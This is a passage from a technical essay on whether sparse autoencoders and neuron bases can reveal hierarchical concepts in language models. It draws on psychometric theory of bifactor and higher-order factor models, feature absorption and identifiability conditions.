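The rest of the factor is uncorrelated with every test. Reversing the sign of this remainder for every person gives a second set of scores that fits the model equally well. The correlation between the two sets is ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or 2ρ² − 1. With two tests loading 0.8, ρ² is 0.78 and the correlation is only 0.56, so a person with a high score in one set could well have a middling score in the other. The correlation rises to 0.89 with ten such tests and to above 0.999 with 2,048, the number of dimensions in a Gemma 2B activation, so this indeterminacy matters much less for networks than for intelligence tests.

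SAEs have a different problem with scores. An encoder gives each latent an exact strength, but another encoder may give different strengths and rebuild the activations equally well. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder with a fixed limit on active latents has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Two analysts could therefore agree on every decoder vector but disagree about which latents are active together, and hence about coverage.

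### What sparsity adds

Rotating the factors doesn't change how well a factor model fits, because the model only has to match covariances. An SAE also limits how many latents are active. Suppose an "owl" latent and a "comma" latent have strengths of (1, 0) on owl tokens and (0, 1) on commas. After a 45-degree rotation, the strengths are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Sparsity therefore singles out the original directions, because every token now needs two latents instead of one. One of the rotated strengths is also negative, which most SAEs do not allow.

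Mathematicians who study dictionary learning, the general problem of describing data with sparse sums, have worked out when the answer is unique. The simplest condition concerns a dictionary that is already known. Its spark is the smallest number of decoder vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, cancels out. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, state the condition for descriptions with at most m active latents:

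spark(D) > 2m

If two descriptions z and z′, each with at most m nonzero entries, give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries, and any 2m or fewer decoder vectors are linearly independent, so z and z′ must be equal.

The toy dictionary with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) has a spark of 3, since any two of the vectors are linearly independent but all three together are not. Descriptions with one latent are unique because the spark is more than twice the number of latents. Descriptions with two latents would need a spark of at least 5 to be guaranteed unique, which is why two different descriptions could rebuild (1.6, 0.8).

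Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so researchers often use its mutual coherence μ instead. This is the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder vectors. The spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so uniqueness is guaranteed if

μ(2m − 1) < 1

Wang and colleagues give a looser condition, μ(m − 1) < 1, which is too weak. The toy dictionary has a coherence of μ = 0.8, so it meets this condition for m = 2 latents, but it still allows two descriptions of the same activation.

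Real SAEs cannot meet the correct condition. Nelson and colleagues train SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on 768-dimensional activations. The condition then requires a coherence below 1/79, or 0.013. But K unit vectors in d dimensions have a coherence of at least √((K − d)/(d(K − 1))), which is 0.033 here. For a dictionary of that size, the condition can guarantee uniqueness with at most 15 active latents.

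This does not mean that the descriptions are ambiguous, because coherence gives a sufficient condition and not a necessary one. Vectors in 768 dimensions with random directions have a spark of 769, well above the 80 that the spark condition asks for. But the spark condition assumes exact reconstruction, and SAEs always leave some error. What matters in practice is whether a large change in strengths can hide inside a small change in the rebuilt activation. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a restricted isometry condition:

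(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The condition has to hold for every z whose active latents come from the patterns found on two inputs. When δ is small, differences in the latents' strengths appear at nearly full size in the activation.

This condition is harder to meet when a parent and child have overlapping decoder vectors. If their cosine is 0.89, δ must be at least 0.89. Moving one unit of strength from the parent to the child changes the strengths by a squared length of 2, but it changes the activation by a squared length of only 2 − 2 × 0.89, or about 0.2, compared with 2 if the vectors were perpendicular. An SAE with ordinary reconstruction error could therefore split the content between "animal" and "bird" in quite different ways with little effect on its score.

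### Why co-occurrence leaves the dictionary open

Even if the strengths are unique once the dictionary is known, an SAE still has to learn the dictionary, which requires data with enough different combinations of latents. One requirement in Nelson and colleagues' proof is that, for every latent, two independently drawn inputs must sometimes share that latent and no other. A strict parent and child violate this requirement. For example, any two inputs that activate "bird" also activate "animal", so they never share "bird" alone.

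Suppose animals in general have the activation (1, 0) and birds have (1, 0.5). The natural dictionary has an "animal" latent that supplies (1, 0) on both and a "bird" latent that adds (0, 0.5) on birds. But the "bird" latent could also take over a share t of the animal content, supplying (t, 0.5) on birds and leaving (1 − t, 0) to the "animal" latent. The two latents reconstruct all the activations exactly for every t from 0 to 1. For every t below 1, the same latents are also active on the same tokens, so neither reconstruction nor the number of active latents determines how much of "animal" belongs in "bird".

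This freedom comes from the data, so a condition on the dictionary cannot remove it. In two dimensions, for example, the two decoder vectors are independent for every t, so requiring independence does not determine t. Examples of birds without animal content would determine the directions, but a strict hierarchy has none.

Even when a unique solution exists, training may not find it. Wang and colleagues made artificial data from 100 random vectors in 80 dimensions, with five active per data point, a setup that almost certainly satisfies the spark condition. After optimal matching, the vectors that ordinary SAEs learned had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true ones. Their own design, which extends the Matryoshka objective so that every latent has a definite place in the order, reached 0.81. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that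 their training algorithm recovers every feature when the data follow a specified statistical model. The guarantee applies to a real network only if the network's activations meet the same assumptions.

### Absorption

At t = 1, the "bird" latent carries all the animal content for birds, so the "animal" latent can be inactive on them. This is called absorption, and a sparsity rule encourages it because fewer latents are active. Suppose 10 per cent of tokens concern animals, including 3 per cent that concern birds. If each latent is active on all the tokens for its concept, the average is 0.13 active latents per token. If the "bird" latent also carries the animal content, the "animal" latent is active on only the other 7 per cent, and the average falls to 0.10.

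| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" latent active | 10 per cent of tokens | 7 per cent of tokens |
| "Bird" latent active | 3 per cent of tokens | 3 per cent of tokens |
| Active latents per token | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Average sum of strengths | 0.115 | 0.104 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage | 100 per cent | 0 |

With the activations (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), separate latents need strengths of 1 and 0.5 on a bird token, a total of 1.5. A single latent whose decoder vector has length one and points along (1, 0.5) needs a strength of only 1.12. The length of a sum of two vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, so absorption also lowers a penalty on strengths unless parent and child have the same direction. In an SAE with a fixed number of active latents, absorption frees a place for another latent on every bird token. The average saving in active latents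 per token equals the child's frequency, however general the parent is.

Coverage has fallen from its highest possible value to its lowest, although the network is unchanged and the dictionary still contains two latents.

David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect absorption in their 2024 paper *A Is for Absorption*. They studied how language models represent the first letter of a word, which is always known. A simple classifier could read the letter from the activation, so the information was present. Yet a latent for words starting with S was inactive on "short", because a latent for the word "short" carried that information instead. They found absorption across hundreds of SAEs, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not eliminate it.

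Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves more generally that an optimal dictionary for an SAE with the usual penalty and an ideal encoder never contains a latent that is active only while another one is. Dorrell's condition uses latent strengths put on the same scale by subtracting each latent's average and dividing by the size of its lowest resulting value, so that an inactive latent has the value −1. For each latent, the negatives of the cosines between its decoder vector and those of the other latents must lie within the range of values that the others take while it is inactive.

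Two independent latents easily meet the condition, because each takes its whole range of strengths while the other is inactive. But whenever "animal" is inactive, "bird" is too, so the value of "bird" is always −1. The condition then requires minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors to equal −1, so the vectors would have to be identical. At any other angle, a small adjustment can improve the SAE's score.

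Splitting and absorption both avoid the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. In splitting, latents for birds, fish and other kinds replace the "animal" latent. Absorption amounts to splitting with a leftover category, here "animals other than birds". Dorrell also shows that splitting has no natural end, since an optimal dictionary can give each data point its own latent if its width is unlimited. The number of levels and the size of the families in a dictionary therefore depend partly on how many latents the analyst allowed.

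To test the theory, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. On the kind of web text the SAE learned from, no pair violated the condition. Low coverage in such an SAE is therefore weak evidence against a hierarchy in the network.

When Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, violations appeared, and they were usually hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loan words, which are rare in English text, was active across much of French Wikipedia, including every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" was active. Coverage measured on French text would make the two latents look like a perfect parent and child, but "as" is not a kind of loan word. High coverage can therefore result from running an SAE on text that differs from its training data.

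These results apply to the ordinary training objective. The design of gated SAEs rules out absorption, and Matryoshka training reduces how much the objective rewards it. Absorption can also be partial, where the parent is still active, but too weakly.

### Hedging in small dictionaries

*Feature Hedging*, a 2025 paper by David Chanin and others, describes the opposite problem in small dictionaries. If an SAE has fewer latents than the network has features, and the features are correlated, its latents mix in parts of features that have no latent of their own. This hedging comes from the reconstruction error and moves the child's content into the parent, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity rule and moves the parent's content into the child.

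Suppose the dictionary has room for an "animal" latent but not a "bird" latent, and 3 in 10 animal tokens concern birds. The activations are again (1, 0) for other animals and (1, 0.5) for birds. Leaving aside offsets and penalties, the single direction with the smallest average squared error is about (0.99, 0.16), 9 degrees from the animal direction towards birds. If half the animal tokens concerned birds, the angle would be 15 degrees. The network represents animals the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from how often the text mentions birds.

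Dorrell derives a similar constraint. Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for labradors, and the labrador feature is active only when the dog feature is. An optimal "dog" latent must then include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the network. This matters for Matryoshka SAEs because their smallest groups act as small dictionaries. This design protects general latents from absorption but makes them prone to hedging, and the resulting overlap between parent and child could be mistaken for evidence that the network builds "bird" out of "animal".

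### Axes that the network fixes

The analyst chooses both the rotation convention and the sparsity rule. The network's own computations might also single out certain directions, which would then determine which directions to use.

In theory this does not happen in the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer in a language model and to which each layer adds its results. The activations with 2,048 numbers in Gemma 2B are of this kind. The next component multiplies the activation a by a matrix W. If one rotates the activation by R and the matrix to match, the result is the same:

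(WRᵀ)(Ra) = Wa

In theory, the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream should have no special meaning. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice they stand out, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. If that is right, the coordinates stand out as a side effect of training, which gives no reason to expect each one to represent a concept.

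In the MLP blocks, by contrast, the network fixes the neurons' axes, because rotating the neurons' inputs changes what the network computes. Each layer has one MLP block, which turns the activation into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately and writes the result back to the residual stream. Suppose the nonlinear function replaces negative values with zero, and two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). The output is (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated 45 degrees clockwise, they become (0, −1.41) and the output is (0, 0), which is still (0, 0) after rotating back.

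An axis that the network fixes may still be hard to interpret. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. The most famous such neuron, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In autumn 2026 several researchers challenged this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He cautions that the figures depend on how many of the weaker activations one examines and on what counts as one thing.

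Neurons may also differ in how general they are because of the network itself. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific cars. This looks much like splitting in SAEs, but here it results from the size of the network rather than an analyst's choice. Cammarata also describes neurons that grow by adding related cases, such as one that first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

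*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) adds measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, the experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one role, or one role whose effects far outweighed those of the others, though some had several distinct roles.

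*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. It finds that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, although those inputs have little in common. The paper also finds that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Neurons therefore supply a set of directions in the residual stream that comes from the network's own training and needs no sparsity rule.

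It is less clear how compact a description in terms of neurons would be. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 models. As the models in the Gemma 3 family grow, the share of neurons needed on each token falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number of neurons needed across all layers rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also reports that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity comes from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. Grouping the tokens by similarity alone made the neurons look almost as selective. The researchers have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

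The case for neurons is also strongest in the MLP layers, while most hierarchy studies examine the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. If so, fixed axes do not remove the need for SAEs or something similar in the residual stream.

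None of these studies tests whether neurons form a hierarchy. Even if a neuron represents only "bird", there may be no "animal" neuron active on the same tokens. Measuring coverage between neurons would avoid absorption by an SAE, but it would require a threshold for counting a neuron as active, because neurons in current language models are rarely at exactly zero. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, which might suggest counting a neuron as active on its top 3 per cent of tokens. Suppose that animals make up 10 per cent of tokens and an "animal" neuron responds equally to all of them, apart from random variation. This threshold would exclude 7 in 10 animal tokens. A "bird" neuron active on the 3 per cent of tokens about birds would then have a coverage of only about 30 per cent, even though the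 "animal" neuron responds to every bird.

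## A general feature beside specific ones or above them

The same directions for "animal" and "bird" could fit two different hierarchies. The general concept might contribute to the activation directly, alongside the specific one, or it might act only by strengthening the specific one. Psychologists face the same choice when they model intelligence test scores. In a bifactor model, general ability raises a person's vocabulary score directly, while in a higher-order model it raises verbal ability, which then raises the score.

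### The proportionality constraint

In the higher-order model, each test measures one group factor, such as verbal ability, and the group factors depend on the general factor. For a test x that belongs to the group with factor F,

x = λF + e

F = βG + √(1 − β²) S

G is the general factor, S is the part of F that is unrelated to G, and e is error. The square root keeps the variance of F at one. Each test has its own λ, but all the tests in a group share β, the loading of their group factor on G.

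The bifactor model leaves out F and gives each test two separate loadings:

x = gG + sS + e

Substituting the second equation of the higher-order model into the first gives

x = λβG + λ√(1 − β²) S + e

This is a bifactor model with g = λβ and s = λ√(1 − β²). John Schmid and John Leiman published the transformation in 1957. Dividing g by s removes λ:

g/s = β/√(1 − β²)

The ratio of general to specific loading is therefore the same for every test in a group. This is the proportionality constraint, and it makes the higher-order model a special case of the bifactor model, as Kadhem and Nikoloulopoulos (2021), in *Bi-factor and second-order copula models for item response data*, show with the same equations. For a group with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and a β of 0.6, the results are:

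| Loading on group factor | General loading | Specific loading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

A bifactor model could instead give the third test a general loading of 0.48 and a specific loading of 0.36. The two factors would still explain 36 per cent of its variance, but the ratio of general to specific loading would be 1.33, which no higher-order model with these other two tests allows.

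The constraint has consequences that an analyst can check in the data. Take three tests from one group and a test k from another. The higher-order model requires that

cov(1, 2) × cov(3, k) = cov(1, 3) × cov(2, k)

If k has a general loading of 0.5, both sides equal 0.101 in the example. With the altered third test, the left side is 0.134 and the right side is 0.097. Such equations are called tetrad constraints. Mansolf and Reise (2017), in *When and why the second-order and bifactor models are distinguishable*, show that the higher-order model implies a set of tetrad constraints that the bifactor model does not, and that data can distinguish the models only to the extent that the data violate this set. If the constraints hold, both models fit, and more data will not distinguish them.

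With nine tests in three groups, the bifactor model has nine general loadings, nine specific loadings and nine error variances, for a total of 27 free parameters. The higher-order model has nine loadings on the group factors, three values of β and nine error variances, for a total of 21. The difference of six is the number of tests minus the number of groups. Yung, Thissen and McLeod proved in 1999 that the higher-order model is nested in the bifactor model. They also proved that the two models become equivalent if the general factor in the higher-order model may also affect the tests directly, so the extra parameters correspond to these direct effects.

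The number of groups also matters. Three group factors have three correlations with each other, and the higher-order model has three values of β to fit them. It can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations, so the general factor adds no information beyond the correlations themselves. With four group factors, the model has only four values of β to fit six correlations, so it can fail. The problem with three group factors also applies to a parent feature above three children if the only evidence for the parent is that the children are correlated.

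### What a better fit is worth

In practice, the bifactor model usually fits better. Cucina and Byle (2017), in *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, gathered 166 comparisons from 31 test batteries and about 1.7 million test takers, and the bifactor model fit better in more than 90 per cent of them. In research on mental disorders, Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased*, reviewed 56 studies that compared a bifactor model with a correlated-factors model, which has no general factor. The bifactor model fit better in 95 per cent of them.

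The bifactor model will always have some advantage in fit, because it can reproduce anything the higher-order model can. Most fit indices therefore include a penalty for extra parameters. CFI and TLI measure how far a model improves on one in which the tests are uncorrelated, and RMSEA measures misfit relative to the number of constraints. SRMR measures the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations, with no penalty. AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, and BIC adds the logarithm of the sample size for each.

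The penalties for extra parameters can be small. Morgan, Hodge and colleagues (2015), in *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models*, give an example with 12 tests in which the higher-order model has a CFI of 0.997. If the bifactor model fitted as well before the penalty, its eight extra parameters would lower its CFI only to 0.995.

Morgan and colleagues also measured how often the indices favor the wrong model. They simulated data from a bifactor, a higher-order and a correlated-factors model, with loadings taken from published studies of cognitive ability, and fitted all three models to every data set. With two sample sizes and two numbers of tests, this gave 36 combinations, each with 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the bifactor model fitted best, for samples of 800 people and four groups of three tests. The last two columns are calculated from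 the published percentages and counts.

| Index | Best or tied, bifactor true | Best or tied, higher-order true | Sole winner, bifactor true | Sole winner, higher-order true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 100 | 83 | 97 | 12 |
| TLI | 100 | 73 | 97 | 11 |
| RMSEA | 100 | 66 | 99 | 16 |
| SRMR | 100 | 77 | 100 | 64 |

How strongly a win supports the bifactor model depends heavily on how ties are counted. If ties count as wins, a win on CFI has a likelihood ratio of 100/83, or 1.2, and raises the model's probability from 50 to 55 per cent. If only outright wins count, the ratio is about 8 and the probability rises from 50 to 89 per cent.

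BIC did much better when the higher-order model was true, selecting it every time. But it also selected the higher-order model in 91 per cent of samples when the bifactor model was true. In samples of only 200 people, that figure was 99 per cent, so a BIC result favouring the higher-order model at that size is almost no evidence against the bifactor model.

These simulations favour the indices because one of the fitted models is always exactly right. Real tests have small complications that no model includes, such as a verbal test that also requires some arithmetic. Murray and Johnson (2013) studied the effect of such complications in *The limitations of model fit in comparing the bi-factor versus higher-order models*. As Morgan and colleagues describe it, they simulated three data sets of 500 people from a higher-order structure based on 21 cognitive tests. The first had no complications,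 and both models had identical CFI, RMSEA and SRMR values. The second had six small correlations between errors and three cross-loadings (loadings on a second group factor) of 0.2. The third had more of both. The bifactor model fitted the second and third better, although the general factor in the simulation affected the tests only through the group factors. But Murray and Johnson used one data set per condition, so we can't tell from their results how much of this was chance.

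This would happen because a cross-loading changes the ratio of a test's general loading to its specific loading. If the third test in the earlier example also loads 0.2 on another group's factor, which has the same β of 0.6, its total general loading rises from 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48. Its specific loading within its own group stays at 0.48, so the ratio rises from 0.75 to 1. A bifactor model can absorb much of this change by adjusting one loading, but a higher-order model without the cross-loading cannot. Researchers typically disregard cross-loadings below 0.3, such as this one.

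Greene and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They simulated 11 measures of mental disorder from three correlated factors (distress, fear, and externalizing problems such as substance use), with no general factor. They generated 500 samples in each of 180 conditions. Some conditions had no complications, while others had one cross-loading or one correlation between errors, with a strength of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

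Without complications, the bifactor model reproduced the true correlations perfectly, as expected with three factors. Most indices showed ties, but AIC and BIC usually favoured the correct model. With one cross-loading and continuous measures, CFI, TLI, RMSEA and SRMR did not identify the correct model in any condition. About two thirds of the comparisons favoured the bifactor model, and the rest were ties.

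Larger samples often made matters worse. With an error correlation of 0.5 between tests of different factors, BIC favoured the bifactor model by 26 points in samples of 2,000 and by 1,171 in samples of 40,000. BIC's penalty for the bifactor model's eight extra parameters rose only from 8 × ln(2,000) = 61 points to 85, while the model's advantage in fit before the penalty grew from about 86 points to about 1,256. Interpretability researchers can easily collect 100 million tokens, and the penalty would then still be only 147 points. With that much data, almost any small error in the simpler model would be enough to reject it.

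### Fit propensity

Counting parameters is also a crude way to measure a model's flexibility. *Rethinking Complexity in item response theory models*, a 2016 poster, contrasts y = x + b with y = e^(xb). Both have one parameter, but changing b only moves the first line up or down, whereas it changes the shape of the second curve. A model's fit propensity is its ability to fit many different patterns of data, including meaningless ones.

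*Parsimony in Model Selection* (Falk and Muthukrishna, 2020) provides software for measuring how well competing models fit random data. The program generates many random correlation matrices, fits each model to all of them and records how well each one fits. If one model fits random matrices much better than its rival, its better fit to real data is weaker evidence in its favor.

Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the complexity of item response theory models*, fitted five models of test answers to 1,000 data sets drawn at random from the space of all possible ones. A bifactor model, an exploratory factor model and two models in which people either have or lack certain skills all had 20 free parameters. The fifth, with a single ability and an allowance for guessing, had 21. The bifactor and exploratory factor models tended to fit any data well, while the fifth model had the least tendency to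 do so. An index that only counts parameters would therefore rate the bifactor model as slightly simpler than the fifth, which is much less flexible.

This experiment did not include the higher-order model. That model is nested in the bifactor model, so it cannot fit any random data set better than the bifactor model does before any penalty for complexity. How much worse it fits has to be measured for each number of tests and groups.

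A large gain in fit can mislead, because a minority of respondents may be responsible for much of it. The Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, which has ten items, five of them worded negatively, is an example. When Falk and Muthukrishna fitted data from 1,127 people, a model with one factor had a CFI of 0.78, and a bifactor model with extra factors for positive and negative wording had a CFI of 0.97. Reise, Kim, Mansolf and Widaman had found in 2016 that one factor was sufficient for most respondents to the scale, and that the bifactor model helped to explain inconsistent patterns of answers.

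### The defence of bifactor models

Cucina and Byle accept that a single comparison proves little, but argue that a large collection of them is stronger evidence. They cite figures from Morgan and colleagues showing that when the higher-order model is true, the bifactor model still fits best or ties for best 64 to 83 per cent of the time. This bias alone would not explain a rate close to 100 per cent across many real data sets.

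The size of the gains strengthens their case. The median improvement in CFI was 0.076, while the average difference was only 0.005 in Morgan and colleagues' samples of 800 people from a true higher-order model with three tests per group. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the typical result. But pooling does not remove a bias that the data sets share. If most test batteries have small cross-loadings, the bifactor model could fit better in nearly every comparison without being the true model for any of the batteries.

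Cucina and Byle reply that researchers should not invoke complications without a theoretical reason to expect them, since enough modifications will make either model fit. They also cite a study by Golay and colleagues that allowed for small cross-loadings from the start and still found that the bifactor model fit better.

Gilles Gignac, another defender of bifactor models, reinterpreted Murray and Johnson's result in 2016. In his simulations, the bifactor model's advantage grew with the violation of proportionality, and TLI favoured the higher-order model when the violation was small. He concluded that Murray and Johnson's complications had favoured the bifactor model because they broke the proportionality constraint, so the fit indices reflected a real failure of the higher-order model. Gignac therefore thinks that users of the higher-order model should explain why the ratios ought to be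 constant, and that users of the bifactor model have no similar assumption to justify.

Molenaar (2016), in *On the Distortion of Model Fit in Comparing the Bifactor Model*, responds that misfit generally increases as a constraint is violated more, and not only in these two models. Gignac is right that a broken constraint counts against the higher-order model as stated, but the broken constraint does not show that the general factor affects the tests directly, because an omitted cross-loading breaks the same constraint.

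### Correlations without a general cause

Both models assume a general factor. Positive correlations among tests are the main evidence for this factor, but they can arise without it. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point in 1916 with what became known as the sampling theory. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

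Suppose there are 1,000 elements with equal variance. A vocabulary test uses a random 640 of them and an arithmetic test a random 490, and each score is the sum of the elements used. On average the tests share about 314 elements, so their correlation is about

314/√(640 × 490) = 0.56

A general factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 predicts the same correlation. More generally, a test that uses a share p of the elements behaves as if it had a loading of √p on a single factor. A factor analysis of many such tests would find a general factor that fits very well, although no element affects every test.

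Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism. Abilities start out independent but help each other to develop. A larger vocabulary, for example, may make it easier to learn to reason about patterns, and the reverse. In a simple version with three abilities, each ends up at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.2 × (sum of the other two abilities)

where the Kᵢ are independent starting endowments with equal variance. Solving the three equations gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two abilities. One factor with loadings of 0.71 reproduces these correlations exactly, but it summarises the outcome of development and does not cause it. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models*, compare such a factor to general health, which is a useful summary of many bodily conditions but not their source.

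Kan and colleagues then asked what happens to the bifactor comparison if abilities influence each other in this way. They simulated 1,000 samples of 1,425 people from each of three models of a common intelligence test with 15 subtests: a bifactor model, a higher-order model, and a network model that links subtests directly and has no factors.

When the higher-order model was true, AIC wrongly selected the bifactor model in 3.3 per cent of samples and BIC never did. Kan and colleagues therefore blame the misleading results of earlier simulations on choosing between models with indices such as CFI, which are not meant for that. But when the network model was true, AIC and BIC selected the bifactor model over the higher-order model every time. This was not an error, because the bifactor model was the better summary of the two, but it still described a general factor that did not exist.

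They consider the network explanation more plausible than a true bifactor model. Real data fit bifactor models imperfectly, as did the data from their network simulations, whereas a true model should fit almost perfectly. This is evidence against the bifactor models tested so far. A more complicated factor model could still be correct, as they acknowledge.

Thomson's theory has a counterpart in neural networks. A network might have many narrow features, such as "alive", "has eyes", "moves by itself" and "can be hunted", instead of one "animal" feature. Owls, sharks and dogs would each activate a different but overlapping set of them. A concept vector computed from labelled texts about animals would average these features into a single direction, which would probably separate animal texts from others very well. An SAE with a small dictionary might also merge them into one latent. Neither result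 would show that the network has a general concept in addition to the narrower features.

### The form an SAE assumes

On an input where a parent P and a child C are both active, and no other latent is, the SAE rebuilds the activation as

â = b + z(P) d(P) + z(C) d(C)

where z is a latent's strength and d its decoder vector. The parent contributes directly, so this is bifactor in form. The same is true of H-SAE, HiSAE and Tree SAE, even though the child there depends on an active parent. A good reconstruction therefore cannot show that the network's "animal" concept works through "bird", because the SAE has no way to express that arrangement.

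The higher-order alternative removes the parent from the decoder and lets it affect the children's strengths:

z(C) = β(C) z(P) + s(C)

Here s(C) is the part of the child's strength that does not depend on the parent. Inserting this into a sum over the children alone shows that the parent's total effect is along the vector

β(C₁) d(C₁) + β(C₂) d(C₂) + …

In this linear version, the network counterpart of the proportionality constraint requires the parent's vector to be a weighted sum of its children's vectors. This is a strong requirement with 16 children and a 2,048-dimensional activation, because a random vector would have on average only 16/2,048, or 0.8 per cent, of its squared length in the space that the children's vectors span.

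The requirement is uninformative for concept vectors computed from the same examples. If every bird text in a collection is about owls, hawks or some other listed kind, the average activation for birds is a weighted average of the averages for the kinds, so the parent's concept vector meets the requirement whatever the network does. Decoder vectors do not have this problem, but a parent whose vector happens to be a sum of its children's vectors could still contribute directly.

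The Schmid–Leiman transformation also shows why it is easy to misname a child latent. In a bifactor model, the specific factor S is what remains of verbal ability after the general factor has been removed, rather than verbal ability itself. Likewise, a child latent in an SAE represents a remainder when its parent is active, as Wittenmayer and colleagues' baked-potato latent did.

The analogy fails in one important respect, because bifactor models normally require the general factor to be uncorrelated with the specific ones. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (Qiao, Chen and Ying, 2024) allows the specific factors to correlate with each other but not with the general factor, because the loadings could then be rotated. A strict hierarchy of latents cannot meet this requirement. If "animal" is active on 10 per cent of tokens and "bird" on 3 per cent, always together with "animal", their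 activity has a correlation of 0.53. Psychologists' rule for separating general from specific content therefore cannot be applied, and how much animal content belongs in the "bird" latent remains undetermined.

SAEs have one advantage over factor models, because researchers judge them by how well they reconstruct the data and not just its correlations. *Refactor Analysis* (Hardy, 2026) examined 200 public data sets and found that how well one factor fit the correlations was only weakly related to how well it could reconstruct people's answers. But SAEs have the same problem of flexibility, since adding a parent latent to a dictionary can never increase the lowest achievable reconstruction error. The parent latent may also improve the reconstruction by representing something the other latents leave out. For example, if owls and bats share a "nocturnal" feature that has no latent, a supposed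 "animal" latent can represent some of it.

### A test where only one child is active

The two models make different predictions about inputs on which a parent has only one active child. Suppose that "bird" is the parent and "owl" the only active child. If the parent works entirely through its children, the activation is

a = b + z(owl) d(owl) + error

The vectors b and d(owl) are fixed, so a change in the parent can only change z(owl), provided that no other child becomes active and the error does not change with the parent. The activation then shifts by

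Δa = Δz(owl) d(owl)

This shift is parallel to the owl vector. On texts where "hawk" is the only active child, the shift must be parallel to the hawk vector. If the parent contributes directly and the child's strength does not change, the shift is Δz(bird) d(bird), which has the same direction on both sets of texts. If both routes exist, the shift is a mixture of the parent's vector and the active child's vector.

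Let the complete vectors for owls and hawks be (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and let the bird vector be (1, 0). The predictions are:

| | Parent works through the child | Parent contributes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on owl texts | parallel to (1, 0.5) | parallel to (1, 0) |
| Shift on hawk texts | parallel to (1, −0.5) | parallel to (1, 0) |
| Cosine between the two shifts | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cosine of owl shift with owl vector | 1 | 0.89 |

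The last row shows that the shift resembles the child's vector fairly closely under either model, because the parent's and child's vectors overlap. Checking for this resemblance therefore does little to distinguish the models. Comparing the shifts between siblings, or measuring the part of the shift perpendicular to the child's vector, is more informative. For owls, this perpendicular part is zero if the parent works through the child, and 45 per cent of the shift's length if the parent contributes directly.

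An analyst could run the test on existing texts by selecting those where "owl" is the only active child and measuring the strength of "bird" independently, for example with a classifier trained on other kinds of birds. The shift would be the average activation on texts with a strong bird signal minus the average on texts with a weak one. Repeating this for hawks and other siblings would show whether the direction of the shift depends on which child is active.

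This test follows from the definitions of the two models. It is unclear whether anyone has run it on a neural network.

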